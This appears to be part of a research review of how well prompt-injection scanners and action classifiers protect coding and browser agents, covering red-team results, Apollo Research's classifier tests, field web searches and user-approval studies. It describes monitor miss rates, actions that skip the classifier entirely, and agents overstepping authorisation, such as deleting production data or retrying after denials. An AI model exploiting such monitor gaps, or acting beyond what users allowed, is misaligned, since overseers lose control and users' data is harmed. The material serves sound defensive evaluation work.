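None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded, but the ten attempts at each of the 72 scenarios are not independent. Applying the rule of three to the scenarios gives an upper bound of about 4%, which means that an attack could succeed at least once in ten tries in up to one in 25 similar scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule would put the success rate per attempt below about 0.4%.

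Even the second bound applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Trajectory Labs chose the scenarios to cover serious harms, so they are not a random sample of the situations that arise when people use Claude Code.

#### How much the scanners contributed

The test gives almost no information about auto mode's scanners, because the models resisted nearly every attack without them. With the safeguards off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%, and it would have been the same with a scanner that missed every injection.

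If that average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance. Anthropic presents the comparison as an illustration of layered defence, but its account of the browser set-up describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model, a description that fits the numbers better.

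The Codex results leave more room for a defence to show an effect. The two rates correspond to 137 successful attempts in Full Access mode and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which Full Access mode removes, rather than from the reviewer.

#### Comparing the two products

Anthropic paid for the test and published the result, which is a reason to check whether the set-up favoured Claude. It put Claude at a disadvantage in one respect, because attacks optimised against one Claude model would normally be expected to work better on other Claude models than on a competitor's. But the attacks were built to exploit weaknesses in Opus 4.7 that Anthropic has had time to correct in its later models.

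GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models ran at "high", so OpenAI's model was not short of computation. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change them. The gap between 0% and 5.83% is too large to be chance in these 72 scenarios, but most of it was present without either company's checks, when the rates were 0.09% and 19.03%.

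### Tests that leave the scanners something to stop

To measure a scanner inside an agent, a tester needs attacks that often succeed without it. The system card for Claude Opus 5 contains several such tests, each comparing the attack success rate with and without some of Anthropic's scanners.

For browser use, Anthropic built 129 environments that it kept out of training. Professional attackers supplied the injections, and Anthropic selected environments in which the agent was certain to encounter them. Ordinary code checked whether each attack succeeded. The "with" results come from tests of the full auto mode, which combines the inbound probes with the outbound classifier.

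Anthropic tested coding and computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface, with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario, compared with ten in the browser test. Anthropic added only the probes in these tests. The table gives results for models that reason at length before acting.

| Test | Scanners added | Model | Attempts that succeeded: without | With | Scenarios broken: without | With |
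|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Probes and classifier | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Probes and classifier | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Probes and classifier | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Coding | Probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
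| Coding | Probes | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The browser result for Opus 4.8 is much better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs result, even though it isn't zero. About 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without the scanners and one succeeded with them, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

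The browser test also suggests that Trajectory Labs' attacks were weak against the newer models. In that test, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 without scanners succeeded, about forty times the average rate for Claude models in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. The set-ups differed in other ways, but a model's attack success rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks.

The browser result also warrants caution. Anthropic made both the environments and the defence. The attackers refined their injections by interacting with the model, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as adapting to the scanners. The baseline is artificial because the product tested, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes. The published comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked in the same environments.

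The browser test shows how rarely an attack got past both the probes and the classifier. Checking whether the two fail independently would also require the miss rate of each on the same attacks.

#### Persistent attackers

The probes alone had a smaller effect, reducing successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding and 28% in computer use. The number of coding scenarios that Shade could break at least once fell by only about a third, from 23 to 15.

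The fall is smaller because the attacker gets 200 attempts. Suppose an attack on some scenario works 5% of the time, and a probe stops 70% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The success rate per attempt falls to 1.5%, but an attacker with 200 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a persistent attacker, a scanner has to reduce the success rate per attempt almost to zero before it offers much protection.

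The newer models' results are harder to compare because so few attacks succeeded. Shade broke 11 coding scenarios against Mythos 5 with the probes on and 8 with them off. The probes presumably didn't help the attacker. In 8,000 attempts, only about 36 succeeded without the probes and 33 with them, and chance largely determined which scenarios those successes fell in.

#### Two generations of scanner

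In an earlier test, Anthropic compared two versions of its safeguards for browser use. The attacker was adaptive and had 100 attempts at each environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards stopped between 5% and 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the new ones stopped between 80% and 86%. The improvement was similar for all four models, so it probably came from the safeguards and not from a quirk of one model. But Anthropic used its own attacker, and people who improve a defence while they have access to the attacker can fit the defence to that attacker.

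### OpenAI's figures and the shared benchmark

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses it to test them. In these tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Part of that gain may come from learning patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. Testing with an attacker kept out of training is a way to check for this problem, and OpenAI does so for half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests.

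Gray Swan's IPI benchmark tests resistance to injection with outside attacks. It measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. OpenAI reports 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement. This gain is smaller than the one on the internal test, as one would expect if some of the internal gain were specific to GPT-Red. However, the two measures aren't equivalent, because the internal test counts single attempts and the IPI benchmark counts groups of 15.

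Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives Sol a score of 20.0% on the IPI benchmark, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810 from the first quarter and April. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested its own models without them. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5. Neither company reports an IPI score for one model both with and without scanners, so these scores can't be used to measure the effect of scanners.

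Anthropic's figures for Sol also show that attack successes cluster. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Some scenarios were much easier to break than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones added little.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026 and found that they differ too much in what they test and disclose for quick comparisons to be reliable. What is tested can also change between releases. Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1 included a product feature that can pass a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. The resulting injection score measures the two models and a classifier together, so an improvement in any of them could raise it.

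### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, helped Anthropic repair auto mode's classifier and then tested it again. The testers described so far did not change the defences they measured.

Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier caught them. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. This tests the outbound check directly, so a miss means the classifier would have allowed a harmful action. The test doesn't measure how often planted text would lead an agent to attempt one.

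Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic says it strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

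The held-out set matters because Anthropic could have caught every attack in the first set by writing a rule for each. On the held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old one caught, so its miss rate would be about 8%. That is close to the combined figure, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to attacks Anthropic had not studied.

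It may not extend much further. The same company made both sets during the same project, so they are probably more like each other than like an unconnected attacker's work. PIGuard's success on the unseen half of BIPIA is limited in the same way.

A classifier can also reduce its miss rate by blocking more of everything. The newly missed attacks are some evidence that this did not happen here, because a classifier that had only become stricter would still catch what it caught before. A comparison of false positive rates before and after the repair would settle the question, but neither company published one. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

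Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of when a monitor should block, which affects how any such test is scored. A monitor can block a risky change when the agent writes it, or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early interrupts work that might never do harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. A tester who expects a block at the first step would count a miss even if the monitor would have stopped the attack later.

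Apollo also notes that giving a monitor more context can expose it to planted text. Anthropic's fix mostly avoids this, because ordinary software can check whether a repository is public without showing the monitor what strangers have written there.

### A successful attack outside the tested set

Also in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a kind of attack not included in Trajectory Labs' set had succeeded against auto mode in most of a small number of runs. The attack exploited the agent's surroundings. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later accepted a reader's point that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction planted by the attacker.

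This is compatible with zero successes in 720 attempts. The bounds of 0.4% and 4% apply only to attacks from the same source as those in the test, all of which tried to make the model follow planted text. They do not limit the success rate of other kinds of attack. Rehberger was attacking a current model, Opus 5, while Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older one. Rehberger also needed to find only one weakness, so his success rate describes that one attack, not the average attack a user might meet.

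Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach, and Willison agrees. These measures limit the damage from any attack that every scanner misses.

These results are more worrying for an ordinary user when attackers can find out more about the agent in advance. Anthropic considers its own adaptive tests harsher than real attacks, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up the agent, and each failed attempt risks discovery. That is reasonable for a company's private system, but anyone can install Claude Code and rehearse an attack on their own copy without that risk. If the agent in the inbox example were a popular product, the stranger could do the same before sending any email, and would only have to guess what the user would ask for.

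## Evidence from scanners in daily use

Almost everything a scanner examines in daily use is harmless, so records of real work are good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring missed attacks. Most published figures are for auto mode's action classifier, the outbound check on whether Claude Code may run a command.

### Auto mode's classifier on real actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. These came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. The table compares the fast filter alone with the full classifier, which adds a reasoning step for actions the filter flags.

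| Stage | False positives, real tool calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the filter had caught. Misses therefore rise about threefold, but dangerous actions are rare. Among 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overeager ones, the second stage would prevent 810 false alarms and let through one more overeager action.

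The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses among 52 overeager actions, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that somebody noticed, and a classifier may be worse at recognising those that nobody did.

None of these figures is a detection rate for injections. An overeager agent goes too far while trying to help, with no attacker involved. The synthetic leaks resemble what a hijacked agent might do, but the test measures the verdict on the action, not the response to planted text. The inbound probe looks for planted text, but neither of Anthropic's two posts about auto mode gives a separate error rate for it.

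Anthropic made these measurements with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. It has since changed the model and given the classifier more information about the user's code repositories, so the current rates may differ.

### People reviewing the same commands

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve risky commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post. They may be careless, or most of the commands may be safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything.

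Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers did coding work, knowing they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

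| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the miss rate would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

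Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own files were at risk. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to read a command that could delete their database, and they know the project well enough to notice a problem. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that people working through a long series of prompts on an unfamiliar project miss most clearly dangerous commands. How often developers miss them in their own projects is unknown. The published results also don't include how many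 safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in those sessions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files in people's own projects and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Such reports leave out cases where a user read the prompt and refused, so they can't provide a miss rate.

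### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions in auto mode with real sessions under manual approval, using data from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

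Users could choose whether to use auto mode at the time. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Auto mode's users may therefore have had fewer accidents regardless of what the classifier did. They could also have had more, if they chose auto mode for longer and riskier jobs.

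The comparison also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic does not report. Suppose the systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, and 60 of the flagged sessions in each mode involved serious harm. The share involving serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although the number of such sessions was the same. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the safety systems more to flag.

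Some of the difference may also come from rules that users had written. By June 2026, 48% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run either any shell command or any script in a language such as Python without asking. Auto mode suspends these rules, but manual mode applies them, so a session in manual mode could have had very little manual review.

### Actions that never reach the classifier

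A classifier's miss rate covers only the actions it examines. If a share s of dangerous actions skips the classifier, and it misses a share m of the rest, then

overall miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m.

With Anthropic's 17% for m, the overall rate would be 25% if one dangerous action in ten skipped the classifier.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both parts in an independent test of auto mode. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks with unclear limits, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when similarly named jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 93 (37%) were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a classifier check because developers can usually undo them through version control.

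| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Most of the unsafe edits came from tasks about deleting old files in cloud storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited a file in the project folder that listed the stored objects. It used the tool that was available and wasn't trying to avoid the classifier.

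These rates don't describe ordinary use. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. The test also used project files to stand in for real systems. In many real projects, editing a list of stored objects would not delete anything in the cloud, so fewer dangerous actions would skip the classifier. The exemption is also limited, according to Anthropic's manual, because Claude Code does not automatically approve edits to certain protected paths unless the user has made available the mode that skips permission checks. The test involved no attackers, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether injections could exploit a similar gap.

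Even when a command reaches the classifier, the information that shows it is dangerous may not. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that deletes old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can be harmless in one project and destroy the source code in another. They built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also damaged a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. This fell to 6.9% when they replaced auto mode's check with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated environment and reports its effects to a judge. Both checks used the same OpenAI model, so the improvement came from the rest of the design, mainly the information about effects.

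By design, OpenAI's Codex doesn't review actions that stay inside its sandbox. In an illustrative summary of internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that these made up 9,280 of every 10,000 actions. The sandbox's restrictions reduce the risk from unreviewed actions, but they don't protect files that the agent may edit.

Some sessions have no classifier. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions, but scripted ones still start in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

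### The cost of a false denial

If every denial ended the task, a 0.4% false positive rate would give a session with 100 reviewed actions a 33% chance of ending because of a false denial, assuming independent errors. Claude Code instead returns the denial to the agent, so the same session would need only about 0.4 extra attempts on average.

Codex also returns the reviewer's reasons to the agent. In OpenAI's summary, 720 actions in 10,000 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven of them. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted the user.

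The seven denials are 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it denied would be a false positive rate if the users were always right. People who approve nearly everything make some mistakes, so a few of those denials were probably correct.

Other operators have published very little. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure can't support either claim because it doesn't separate correct denials from false ones. At a 0.4% false positive rate, false alarms alone would cause a denial in about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions.

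Recovery doesn't always work. In Ji and colleagues' tasks about restarting services, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 legitimate actions, partly because the agent retried blocked commands one by one and was denied again. Clustered false denials can quickly reach auto mode's limit of three in a row, when the user has to step in.

Wu and colleagues' tests suggest that denials can also keep agents from finishing tasks. On 682 coding tasks with hidden dangers, an agent with no approval system completed 57.4% without causing harm, and one with auto mode completed 44.0%. Auto mode did reduce the share of tasks that ended in harm, from 19.7% to 14.8%. The two agents ran in different software, which may explain some of the difference in completed tasks. But a system that ran inside Claude Code and never blocked anything completed 54.1%, so denials probably explain much of the difference.

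Letting the agent continue after a refusal also gives a hijacked agent another chance. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous attempts and its verdicts are independent, at least one of three such attempts would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the classifier is likely to judge similar commands alike. Users face the same uncertainty when they refuse requests themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, one person described how the agent tried another approach after they refused several requests. They couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

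### Injections found on the public web

It is still unclear how often agents encounter planted instructions, but several groups have searched the web for them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Manual checks showed that only 12,075 (43%) of the 27,860 matches were instructions aimed at an AI system. The rest included tutorials and articles about prompt injection. In a similar search, Google found that most simple matches were harmless discussions of the subject.

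The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. At that rate, a scanner that caught every injection and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pages would raise about 124 false alarms for each real injection. The true rate of planted text is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording. Agents don't visit pages at random, and no comparable count exists for private email or documents.

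Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services and sorted all 15,387 by apparent purpose. Some cases have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Cases |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly with requests for nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting content or personal information from reuse | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
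| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these texts are website owners' attempts to keep AI systems away. Whether a scanner should flag them depends on what it is built to detect. A copyright notice that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions is malicious under Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2, but a scanner built to find dangerous instructions should let it through.

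The texts rarely worked in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models reading pages as plain text complied most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the format preserved more of the page's structure, models complied in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials. The task was to summarise pages, so the results provide little evidence about agents that can make payments.

Later searches also found few serious attacks. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined the technical information that web servers send with a page and browsers don't normally display. Among 217 million responses, it found 7,959 sites that addressed AI agents in their headers, but only 30 injection attempts. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents and would have little reason to understate the threat.

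Some attempts are more serious. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Google also found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gave no counts and its search left out most social media.

These searches count planted texts, and none of them measures how many a scanner caught while protecting a working agent.

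### Why misses are hard to count

A missed injection raises no alarm, so an operator has to find it some other way. If one tool result in 100,000 contains an injection and the scanner catches 80% of them, a reviewer would have to read about five million unflagged results to find ten misses. A second detector could scan these results instead, but at a 0.1% false positive rate it would flag about 5,000 harmless ones. It might also miss the same injections as the first.

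Relying on reports of damage is no better, because an injection that the agent ignored does no damage, and a user may never learn that data was stolen. Privacy also limits the search for injections. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, for example, had to leave out every customer who had not agreed to the use of their data.

An operator can avoid these problems by planting known attacks in realistic sessions and counting how many the scanner catches, as Apollo Research did with auto mode's classifier. The resulting miss rate would apply to real attacks only if they resembled the planted ones, and the web searches have so far found few serious attacks to imitate.
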